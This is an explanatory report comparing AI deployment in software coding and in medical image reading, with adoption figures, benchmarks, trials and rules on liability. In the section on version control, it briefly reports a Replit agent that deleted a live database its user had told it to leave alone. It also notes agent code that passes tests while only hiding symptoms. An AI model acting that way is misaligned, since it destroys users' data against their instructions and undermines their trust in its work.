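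Agents spread more slowly in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) reports that, across a million such projects, agents were named as co-authors on 2% of pull requests in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026. GitHub's total also includes private and brand-new projects, and the two counts use different methods to detect agents.

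Estimates of spending on AI coding tools vary. The research firm Gartner, in *Leading in Enterprise AI Coding Agents Requires More Than Product Momentum*, put the market at $9.8 billion to $11.0 billion a year as of April 2026. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in *2026* (2026) that companies were spending $34.0 billion a year by September. That was 44% of their spending on AI applications and 7.7 times the 2025 level. The report draws on a survey of almost 400 American business decision-makers, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. The two estimates probably cover different products, so the difference doesn't show how fast the market grew between April and September.

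### When people stopped reading every change

In February 2025 Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for accepting whatever the AI writes without reading it, which he thought acceptable for throwaway weekend projects. Within months, people were merging agents' code into shared projects with no recorded review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller et al., 2026) followed open-source projects on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that people merged had no recorded human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones.

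The apparent return to normal after a brief period of carelessness depends on who counts as a reviewer. The developer who set the agent to work was the only person who examined 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

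Other counts of pull requests without human review are much higher. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 84% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects had either no recorded review or a review only by other agents. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites another count, in which 61.4% had no recorded human review. However, a maintainer can read a change without commenting, and Baltes (2026) points out in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* that reviews held inside a conversation with an agent leave no trace in the pull request.

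Company policies are clearer evidence, because they state that no person has to review the code. In early 2026, the web company Vercel let an agent review and merge 58% of the pull requests in its largest code repository, according to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's system for automatically approving low-risk changes had merged more than 331,000 of them by May 2026, some of which people reviewed afterwards. In November, the maintainers of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, adopted an open-source version of the idea for their own pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

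The practice may be even more common. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a November 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code the same agents wrote. A company that sells AI code review paid for the survey, and humans may also review the code at some of these organisations.

People still read a lot of code, even at the companies that build the agents. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers review Claude's changes and decide what to merge. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) writes that he knows of no valuable production system that agents have built and maintained without substantial human review. Lamb helps run Apache DataFusion, an open-source database engine, where open pull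 requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours.

So unattended use began in 2025 and had become official policy at some large companies by 2026, but only for changes they consider low-risk.

### An unlikely place for early automation

The hypothesis that AI reaches regular and bounded work first wrongly predicts that programming would come late. Programming isn't regular, because programmers automate their own repetition. They usually put a solution they have needed twice in a library, so the work that remains is mostly new. Programming isn't bounded either, since a request to make an online checkout faster might require investigating the database, the code that runs in the browser or the servers of a payment company.

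Some of Russell and Norvig's dimensions also make programming look hard. The files contain the code but not what the customer wants, colleagues change the same project, and a choice of data format can constrain the work for years. Other dimensions make it look easier, because programs change in separate steps, the same input normally gives the same output, and the project mostly stays the same while the assistant computes.

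One of the setting's four other advantages for an AI system is that the work is text, so a coding agent receives every file in full. Amazon's picking arm, by contrast, rejected many items because its software couldn't identify them.

Coding agents can also work in a sandbox, a disposable copy of the project and the machine it runs on. If an agent wrecks the copy, it can get a fresh one in seconds. A robot that breaks a jar of sauce while practising has to wait for someone to clean the floor.

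Programmers also have automatic checks. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, and a test suite runs the program on prepared inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. These checks make an unreliable model more useful. When OpenAI tested Codex on a set of programming problems in 2021, the model solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each. With 100 attempts at each problem, it solved 70.2% at least once. A programmer with good tests could therefore have used them to find the correct attempts and solved more than twice as many problems with the same model.

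Finally, version control keeps every earlier state of the project, so a team can undo a bad change in minutes. This lowers the cost of an error in the break-even formula. Version control can restore the code, but it can't reverse what the code has already done, such as leaking a password or charging a customer twice. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database that its user had told it to leave alone.

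Coding also meets Karpathy's conditions for practice because it has resettable sandboxes and automatic scoring. Programmers wrote tests and kept old versions to protect themselves from their own mistakes, and these practices turned out to help AI too. However, a test covers only what someone thought to test. Lamb still sees a lot of AI-written code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem or hides a symptom without fixing its cause.

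### Scores and use, year by year

OpenAI published HumanEval, the test it used to evaluate Codex, in July 2021, about a week after GitHub previewed Copilot. Each of its 164 short problems describes a Python function, and a program checks the model's code by running it on test cases. Leading models' scores passed 90% in 2024.

SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton and elsewhere released in October 2023, is closer to a programmer's job. It contains 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. The system receives a project's code and the text of one report or request, and has to change the code to resolve it. It succeeds if the tests that failed before now pass and the ones that passed before still pass. At first, the best model solved about 2% of the tasks. In 2024 OpenAI paid programmers to pick out 500 tasks with clear descriptions and fair tests, and this subset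 is called SWE-bench Verified.

| Year | Use | Scores of leading models |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | Copilot previewed, then sold | HumanEval 29% |
| 2023 | 44% of surveyed developers use AI tools | HumanEval 67%, SWE-bench 2% |
| 2024 | 62% use AI tools | HumanEval above 90%, SWE-bench Verified 49% |
| 2025 | 14% use agents daily at work | SWE-bench Verified 81% |
| 2026 | 37% use agents daily, and agents draft over 40% of pull requests on GitHub | SWE-bench no longer separates the best models |

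Anthropic says that SWE-bench saturated within about two years, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says 80% of its production code is Claude-written*. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the Verified subset in early 2026, because faulty tests caused many of the remaining failures and models had seen some of the solutions in training.

Harder tests replaced the earlier ones. The company Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro, a set of 1,865 longer tasks, in September 2025, and the best models at first solved only about 23% of them. METR also lengthened the tasks it uses to measure time horizons.

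Autocomplete went on sale when models still failed most of a test of short coding exercises. A forecaster who expected tools to sell once they matched programmers would have been at least two years late. Agents, by contrast, came into wide use after scores had climbed. An agent that fixed 2% of bugs, as in 2023, would have wasted its user's time. By the time Claude Code opened to the public, the best models solved more than 70% of SWE-bench Verified.

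Even for agents, a large change in use came with only a small change in scores. Menlo Ventures reports that agents' traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, tripled in the week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The model solved 81% of SWE-bench Verified, only four points more than the best earlier Claude model. Menlo Ventures thinks the release let agents carry out long tasks with little supervision for the first time. SWE-bench Verified tests single bug fixes, so it barely measures that ability.

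### Whether the market drives the benchmarks

Scores may have risen because AI laboratories trained their models for a market they wanted. The timing gives some support for this. OpenAI built HumanEval to measure the model behind a product that was about to go on sale, and it later paid to repair SWE-bench. Menlo Ventures estimates that yearly revenue from the laboratories' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in one year, which gives a laboratory a strong reason to spend its training budget on code.

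A rival explanation is that code is good to train on because it is plentiful and a computer can score it. One way to separate the explanations is to look at work that is easy to train on or has a large market, but not both. Mathematical proofs that a computer can check have almost no commercial market, yet Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof on them and used it to solve olympiad problems in 2024. Healthcare is a much larger industry than software, but most of its work is hard to score automatically. Excluding the laboratories' own products, companies spent $3.7 billion a year on healthcare AI and $10 billion on coding AI, again by Menlo Ventures' estimate.

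Both comparisons suggest that automatic checking influences what AI companies train their models to do more than market size does, though regulation also holds healthcare back. Once the laboratories could see the sales, money probably drove the fast rise in coding scores. Either way, high coding scores and early deployment share a cause, so the scores are not an independent predictor of deployment.

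### What happens when researchers randomise the tools

Programmers can tell in seconds whether code passes its tests, but they find it much harder to tell whether the AI has saved them time.

In a 2022 experiment that GitHub helped run, 95 programmers wrote a simple web server, and the half who had Copilot finished 55.8% faster. The task was short, and everyone started from scratch. Cui, Demirer and colleagues used data from a much larger field experiment, covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Each company gave Copilot to a randomly chosen group first. Developers with access completed 26% more tasks, measured mainly by pull requests, and less experienced developers gained most. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%, and developers can raise their count by splitting the same work into smaller pull requests.

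METR's trial, which ran from February to June 2025, measured how long coding tasks took. It recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

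Sixteen people are a small sample, and these developers knew their projects so well that an assistant could help them little. They also used the models of early 2025. METR therefore began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, according to Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. The design broke down because more and more developers refused to take part, not wanting to work without AI, which makes the measured benefit too small (METR, 2026). For example, if AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the rest, but the developer keeps those five out of the trial, the trial will measure no benefit.

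*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blog post that reanalyses the data, estimates an overall gain of 6%. The gain was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit, so their guesses had some predictive value. METR calls its data an unreliable signal of the current effect.

Developers adopted coding assistants in large numbers during the same period in which METR's trial measured a slowdown. The break-even formula assumes that a firm can see its costs and savings, but the developers in the trial believed the tools had sped them up. First paid use and majority use may therefore depend less on the true gain than on how the tool feels to use, particularly when a subscription costs a few minutes' wages.

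### Code with good tests and code with costly mistakes

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, consisted of about 535,000 lines of code in the language Zig until 2026. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, the only engineer supervising the work, used Anthropic's Claude to rewrite it in another language, Rust, in 11 days.

The project was unusually easy to check. Sumner, quoted by Willison, explains that Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they ran unchanged on the new version and showed whether it behaved like the old one. The old code also specified every detail of what the new code should do. Rust's compiler added another check by rejecting many memory-handling mistakes that Zig's accepts.

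Sumner did not expect the experiment to work, but changed his mind a few days in, when a high proportion of the tests were passing. He mostly watched the agents' output and, when he found a fault, changed their instructions so that they would fix it. The pull request added more than a million lines. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need more than a year of full-time work to read it, so he had to rely mostly on the tests to check the code. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, and he used a model that was not yet public.

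Bun's test suite, which had existed long before 2026, made it a suitable project to port, but the port could not happen until a more capable model became available that year.

Companies decide for themselves which code a person must review. At Vercel, a language model labels each change as low or high risk, at a cost of about five cents. Changes to styling, documentation and tests count as low risk. Changes to login, payments, security and infrastructure count as high risk, and a person must approve them. The team reversed none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two of the 513 that people reviewed. By the rule of 3/n, the true reversal rate for unreviewed changes is below about 0.45%, so the result shows that skipping review did little harm, but it doesn't show a benefit.

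The model's risk labels and human review are both imperfect. The model gave a low-risk label to 8% of the security changes it checked. More than half of the approvals before the experiment came without a comment, and during the experiment a person approved the one change that caused an incident after the model had flagged it.

Meta's rules for agent-written changes are stricter. They exclude code involved in financial reporting. A statistical model ranks each change by its risk of causing an incident, and only the safest 20% go forward, or the safest 50% for kinds of task that have gone 60 days without causing an incident. A language model then reads the change and must find only safe edits, such as removing unused code. Adams and colleagues report that Meta reverses these changes a third as often as others and that they cause incidents one fiftieth as often. Those ratios are weak evidence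 about the value of human review, because the system selects only changes predicted to be safe.

Meta's task types are narrow, repetitive and bounded by rules. Regularity helps determine which code people use without reading it, though it did not determine whether coding assistants came early.

Strong tests and low harm often go together, so it helps to look at code that has one without the other:

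| | Mistakes do little harm | Mistakes do serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Strong automatic checks | Removing unused code at Meta: no advance reading required | Flight-control software: independent verification required |
| Weak automatic checks | Weekend projects, page styling: often nobody reads it | Login, payments: a person must approve |

Flight-control software is among the most thoroughly tested code. At its strictest level, the aviation standard DO-178C requires tests showing that each condition in every decision can change that decision's outcome. It also requires someone other than the author to do much of the verification. Weekend projects may have no tests, yet their owners run the code without reading it. In these examples, the harm a mistake could cause is a better predictor of whether people read the code than the strength of the tests. Bun is a partial exception, since many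 companies depend on it but its very good test suite could replace much of the reading.

Security is the hardest case because mistakes can do serious damage and are difficult to test for. A login page can pass its tests by accepting every right password and rejecting every wrong one, yet still let an attacker run database commands by typing them into the name field. According to Dubach, the security company Veracode gave 80 coding tasks to more than 100 models, and 45% of the resulting code contained a flaw from a standard list of serious weaknesses.

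### Dates and ratings

| | Coding assistants |
|---|---|
| First paid use | 2022 |
| Unattended use | 2025 in open-source and personal projects, 2026 as policy at large companies |
| Majority use | 2024 |
| Task environment | Natural, varied and open-ended, but entirely digital, resettable and quick to check |
| Cost of an error | Low for most changes, high for security, payments and safety-critical code |
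| Market size | More than $200 billion a year in the United States |
| Human-level test results | 2024 on short functions, 2025 on bug fixes in real projects |

The market figure is the number of American software developers, about 1.7 million, multiplied by a typical salary of about $133,000. The date of first paid use could be earlier, because Tabnine, a smaller company, was selling AI code completion in 2019.

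The year of human-level test results is the least certain entry. Neither HumanEval nor SWE-bench includes a score for people working under the same conditions, so treating 90% and 81% as human level is a judgement. Programming contests allow a direct comparison. DeepMind's AlphaCode performed about as well as the median contest competitor in 2022, the year Copilot went on sale, so by that standard human-level results and paid use came in the same year.

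## AI that reads medical images

Radiologists got their first commercial software for reading scans more than twenty years before programmers began paying for coding assistants. The models behind those assistants still failed most tests at the time. By 2008 radiologists were using scan-reading software on most American mammograms, although large studies found that it didn't help them detect more cancers.

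### Software that spread without helping

This early software is called computer-aided detection, or CAD. Its engineers chose features that suggest cancer, such as clusters of white specks and masses with spiky edges, and wrote programs to look for them. A radiologist read the mammogram first, then switched on the program's marks and looked again at each marked spot.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices in the United States, approved CAD for mammograms in 1998. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, was paying for it by 2002. Clinics used CAD on 74% of mammograms in 2008, according to the review article *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

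Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which started using computer-aided detection (CAD) between 1998 and 2002. After those seven adopted CAD, the share of women without cancer whom their radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%. The share of cancers they caught rose from 80.4% to 84%, but chance could explain that rise. Overall accuracy, measured by the area under the curve (AUC), fell from 0.919 to 0.871. The AUC is the probability that a reader rates a random woman with cancer as more suspicious than a random woman without it.

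Film and inexperience with the software may have affected the results at these clinics. Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) therefore looked at 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without CAD.

The main problem was false marks. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 women screened have cancer, and that CAD marks 4 of the cancers plus one harmless spot on every mammogram. The radiologist must then look at 250 harmless marks for each real one. Some radiologists will learn to ignore the marks, and others will call back healthy women to be safe.

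Clinics had a financial reason to use CAD anyway. If an insurer pays $10 for each use of a program that costs the clinic $3, the clinic gains $7 per mammogram whether or not the marks are right. A forecaster in 1998 could have known how uniform mammograms are, how harmful a missed cancer is, how much the work was worth and how the software scored in tests, and still not have foreseen this incentive. A radiologist still read every image, which limited the harm from CAD's errors and helps explain why clinics were willing to try it, but not why three quarters of mammograms went through a program with no measurable benefit.

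Expert opinion took time to change. A year after Fenton's paper, Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, still expected CAD to become increasingly important. European screening programmes pay two radiologists to read each mammogram, and CAD could potentially replace one of them. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012), in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, screened 1,049 abstracts and judged the evidence insufficient to tell, and the programmes kept the second reader.

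### Hinton's forecast and what happened to radiologists

With deep learning, engineers no longer had to choose the features, because a neural network learns them from labelled images. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of the technique, told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected deep learning to outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

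A year later a Stanford team led by Pranav Rajpurkar and Jeremy Irvin presented CheXNet, a network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. The team trained it on 112,120 public X-rays, using labels that another program had extracted from radiologists' reports, and tested it on 420 X-rays that four radiologists had also read. They compared CheXNet with the radiologists by F1 score, which combines the share of pneumonia cases a reader finds with the share of the reader's pneumonia diagnoses that are correct. The maximum is 1. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387.

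Both scores are low because the radiologists often disagreed with each other, and their opinions were the only measure of the right answer. The radiologists also worked without the patient's history, earlier X-rays or a side view. The test therefore showed that a network could match radiologists at a reduced version of one of their tasks. The technology has improved since, and *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, an overview from June 2026, describes chest X-ray models as performing at expert level.

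Radiologists have nevertheless become scarcer, and they are well paid. Their average salary in the United States was $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Britain was short of 2,300 radiologists that year. Its hospitals spent a record £362 million on outsourcing, extra sessions and temporary staff, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. radiologist staffing lags EU peers, RCR census shows*. The technologists who operate the scanners are also scarce, and the San Francisco Bay Area alone is short of about 600, according to Jones (2026) in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*.

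Demand for scans explains much of this. The British radiology workforce grew by 4.7% in 2024, while demand for CT and MRI scans grew by 8%, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology 2024 Workforce Census*. If both rates held for five years, each radiologist would have 17% more of these scans to read. AI would have to cut the reading time per scan by a seventh to keep each radiologist's workload level.

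Hinton acknowledged in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. His claim about AI's ability held up fairly well for some tasks, but his conclusion about staffing did not. Radiologists were in short supply in the decade after his 2016 advice.

### Why the workload has not fallen

In Britain, 75% of radiology departments used AI in 2025, up from 69% a year earlier, according to the Royal College of Radiologists (*AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*). The most common use, in 58% of departments, is to point out features of interest on a scan. The College says AI has not yet reduced radiologists' workloads overall.

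That kind of help saves little time because the radiologist who signs the report still has to look at the whole image and also has to judge the software's marks. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says detection tools can slow radiologists down for this reason (Imaging Technology News, *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026). In the break-even formula, the cost of checking (k) rises and the wage saving (w) is very small, so any benefit has to come from fewer missed diagnoses.

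In radiotherapy planning, by contrast, software outlines the tumour and the organs around it, and a cancer specialist corrects the outline. Correcting it takes much less time than drawing it by hand, and 76% of the British cancer centres that use AI this way say it reduces their workload. AI that drafts reports also replaces work a doctor would otherwise do, and 24% of the radiology departments that use it report a lighter workload. This is the highest share for any use of AI in radiology, yet only 11% of departments use AI to draft reports.

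In June 2026 the FDA gave a "breakthrough" designation to First Read, an Aidoc program that drafts reports on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation speeds up the FDA's review but doesn't allow Aidoc to sell the program.

### How regular a scan is

Medical imaging looks like an ideal setting for AI. Nearly every scanner stores its images in the same standard format, DICOM, and a program can treat each image as one question with a short list of answers. The image does not change while the program runs, and hospitals have archives of millions of past images with written reports.

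John Zech and colleagues (2018) showed how much the images still differ between hospitals. They trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from three American institutions. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from a hospital they hadn't trained on. One network had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data, and 0.815 on X-rays from elsewhere.

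This was partly because the networks could almost always identify which hospital an X-ray came from, using clues such as the metal marker that technologists place beside the patient. At one hospital 34% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, and at another only 1% did. A rule that guessed "pneumonia" for every X-ray from the first hospital and none from the second would have scored 0.861 on the combined data. A network that relies on this shortcut can therefore do well when tested on data from the same hospitals, but the shortcut doesn't help it anywhere else.

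A program's accuracy can also drift after installation as hospitals buy new scanners, treat different patients and revise their diagnostic criteria. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that "normal" has no agreed definition. Signs of age or an old operation may be normal for one patient and alarming for another.

The range of possible findings is also wide. ChestEye, a program from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, detects 75 conditions on chest X-rays, but these cover only 90% of diagnoses, according to *Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence algorithm*.

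Much of a radiologist's work lies outside the image altogether:

- deciding whether a patient needs a scan and how the technologist should take it;
- comparing the scan with earlier ones and with the patient's history;
- carrying out biopsies, stroke treatment and other procedures with images as a guide;
- discussing difficult cases with surgeons and cancer specialists;
- supervising technologists and teaching trainees.

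Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss. This patient may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal, so a program that correctly answers "normal" has done only part of the doctor's task.

Dhanoa and colleagues (2013) timed radiologists at three Vancouver hospitals and found that they spent about 36% of the working day interpreting images. Software that read half of all scans with no human check would therefore free about 18% of a radiologist's time.

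### Authorised devices and hospitals that use them

The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries when it was updated on 4 September 2026, and 76% of them were for radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). At the end of March the list had 1,524 entries, 1,164 of them in radiology. The largest supplier was the scanner maker GE HealthCare with 130, according to RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors*.

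The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices shows which devices companies may sell, not whether anyone uses them. Most companies get a device onto the list by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which usually doesn't require a trial in patients. Many of the radiology devices sharpen images or measure organs rather than diagnose disease.

Surveys of use give lower figures and measure different things. In 2022, 44% of 491 respondents from American hospitals used AI imaging tools for patient care, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025). More recently, half of 215 members of the Society of Breast Imaging used an FDA-cleared tool to detect cancer, and they reported smaller gains than they had expected, according to RT Medical's *What radiologists expected from AI, and what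 they report*. Neither sample represents all American hospitals.

The British census is stronger evidence because every department head answered it. But a department counts as an AI user even if it runs only one program on one type of scan. So although 75% of departments use AI, AI probably helps to read a much smaller share of scans.

### Who pays and who is liable

Medicare later included the payment for computer-aided detection (CAD) in the price of a mammogram, so clinics no longer earned extra by using the software. Some newer tools have their own payments. From 2020 Medicare paid hospitals up to $1,040 extra per patient for software that detects blocked arteries in the brain, and from 2021 American clinics could use a dedicated billing code for AI that examines the eyes of people with diabetes. Without such a payment, a hospital has to cover the software's cost from savings, and tools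 that add a step to reading images save little.

Payment also affects how doctors view software that reads scans on its own. Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026) reports that Wendie Berg, a breast radiologist, expects such software to cause "dramatic shifts in compensation" because many American breast radiologists now earn most of their pay per examination.

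Suppose a radiologist earns $15 per mammogram and spends two minutes on each of 80 easy ones and eight minutes on each of 20 hard ones. That comes to about $281 an hour. If software reads the easy ones and the fee stays the same, the radiologist earns $112.50 an hour on the rest.

Liability also discourages unattended use. The doctor who signs a report usually answers for it, and the instructions for commercial imaging AI typically hold the doctor responsible for every decision. In a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025), mock jurors were more likely to blame a radiologist for missing a brain bleed if AI had flagged it. A radiologist who expects this has good reason to check every mark the AI makes, even when most of them are false.

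When no doctor signs the report, it is unclear who pays for a mistake. Nash and colleagues describe disagreement in Britain over whether the manufacturer or the hospital should be liable, and they expect courts to settle part of the question. The American company that sells the leading diabetic eye test accepts liability and insures itself.

### A trial with 106,000 women

European screening programmes can replace one of their two readers with software and still have a doctor read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström et al., 2026) reports a Swedish test of this approach, the first randomised trial of AI in breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other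 group, software estimated the risk from each mammogram, sent low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas.

The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed within about two years of a clear screening. These cancers are often aggressive, and a better screening method should leave fewer of them.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
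|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, 35% lower to 18% higher). The trial was designed to rule out a rate more than 20% higher, which it narrowly did. Interval cancers, like road deaths, are so rare that they are slow to measure, and proving a real 12% reduction would take roughly 600,000 women in each group.

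In the trial's interim results, radiologists did 44% fewer readings, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). From a baseline of two readings per woman, this means about 88% of the women in the AI group had a single reader.

The 80.5% figure needs more caution than the workload figure. Random assignment should put similar numbers of women with cancer in each group, yet doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer diagnosed afterwards. Some of the additional 65 may be due to chance, and others may be slow-growing cancers that would have shown up years later or never. If all 65 were left out, the AI group's share of cancers found at screening would be 76.9%, about three points above the control group's instead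 of nearly seven.

The gain came from invasive cancers rather than from cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, which are more often harmless. This suggests that many of the extra cancers were dangerous. The next rounds of screening will give better evidence, because if AI finds dangerous cancers early, radiologists should find fewer of them in the same women later.

The trial covered one country, one type of mammography machine and one AI system, and the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Gommers stresses that the trial doesn't support replacing radiologists, since at least one of them read every mammogram. The full results came almost five years after the first participant joined, so hospitals now have strong evidence about software from 2021.

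### Software that decides alone

In a few uses, no doctor reads the image before the result takes effect. The oldest is a test for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. The FDA authorised the program, then called IDx-DR and now LumineticsCore, in April 2018. It works like this:

1. A member of staff at an ordinary clinic photographs both eyes with a specified camera.
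2. The software checks the quality of the photographs and asks for new ones if they are poor.
3. It gives one of two answers: see an eye specialist, or come back in twelve months.

In a trial with 900 people at ten clinics, the program identified 87% of those who had more than mild disease and cleared 91% of the rest. Google researchers had already published results in 2016 in which research software matched eye doctors at reading photographs.

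Chest X-rays followed in Europe in 2022, when Oxipit launched ChestLink, the first product with European certification for reading them autonomously, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. According to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, ChestLink signs off X-rays on which it finds nothing abnormal and sends all others to a radiologist. A clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, uses it for check-ups of employees and drivers. The clinic takes 110,000 chest X-rays a year, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*.

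Software that reads X-rays would wrongly clear a much smaller share of them at check-ups, because most people there are healthy. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which such software caught more than 99% of abnormal X-rays. In a British set of 82,761 chest X-ray reports, described in AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, 55% were not normal. At a miss rate of 1%, the software would wrongly clear about one in 180 of those X-rays. If only 1% of the X-rays at a check-up clinic are abnormal, it would wrongly clear one in 10,000 at the same miss rate.

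The software is also more useful at the check-up clinic. When set to catch 99% of abnormal X-rays, it cleared only 28% to 67% of the normal ones in the same studies. At those rates, it would remove 13% to 30% of all X-rays in the British set from radiologists' lists, and could remove up to two thirds at a clinic with almost no abnormal X-rays.

Breast screening came last, in September 2026, when the Berlin company Vara received European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them. About 97% of screening mammograms are normal. Constantin (2026) notes in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the certificate covers only organised screening, not women who already have symptoms, and that the company's main study tested a different way of using the software.

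Vara says that drift at new sites and the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, were bigger obstacles than accuracy. It responded with a monitoring program that tracks cancer detection and recall rates at each site and returns the site to full human reading if these rates move outside set limits. Vara has a product to sell, but its account fits the results of Zech's study.

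### What explains the exceptions

All three programs have narrow bounds, because each answers one question about one type of image from a defined group of people. Narrow bounds can't be the whole explanation, because software that detects blocked brain arteries also answers one question, but it alerts a specialist and doesn't decide on treatment.

The consequences of an error explain more. A missed stroke can disable someone within hours, while diabetic eye disease usually develops over years, so a second test can catch what the first one missed. If the misses were independent, two yearly tests would both miss fewer than 2% of cases. In practice the software may miss the disease in the same eye twice, but the disease also becomes easier to see as it progresses. A false alarm leads to one visit to a specialist. Normal mammograms fit this pattern less well, since a missed cancer can kill, and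 their certification came eight years after the eye test's.

Specialists are scarce in all of these fields, but scarcity matters most when patients would otherwise not be examined at all. Suppose that 100 people have diabetic eye disease and only 50 visit a specialist, who finds all 50 cases. A clinic that tests all 100 with software finds 87. Because half the cases are missed without the software, the human error rate (h) in the break-even formula is 50%, and a program far less accurate than a specialist still helps.

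A shortage of radiologists is not enough to bring AI into use without human review. About 330,000 X-rays in Britain were waiting more than 30 days for a report, yet autonomous reporting is illegal there because rules on medical radiation require a human to sign each report. Data protection law would also let patients refuse it. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI. At a Singapore clinic described in *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, AI sorts the X-rays, but radiologists still report all of them.

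The exceptions are not widely used. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023) searched a large database of American insurance claims and found 15,097 claims for AI examinations of diabetic eyes up to mid-2023. About 38 million Americans have diabetes. The database doesn't cover every insurer, but even ten times as many examinations would reach only a small share of these people. Vara doesn't expect screening programmes to adopt its autonomous mode immediately, because their guidelines don't yet provide for it.

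The first certificate for software that reads mammograms on its own came nine years after CheXNet. If institutions set the pace of deployment, such a delay is expected for a task where mistakes can kill. A defender of benchmarks can answer that CheXNet's test was too easy, and that software able to cope with any hospital arrived much later. Zech's results support the benchmark explanation, while the British ban supports the institutional one, since it applies however accurate the software is.

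### Dates and market size

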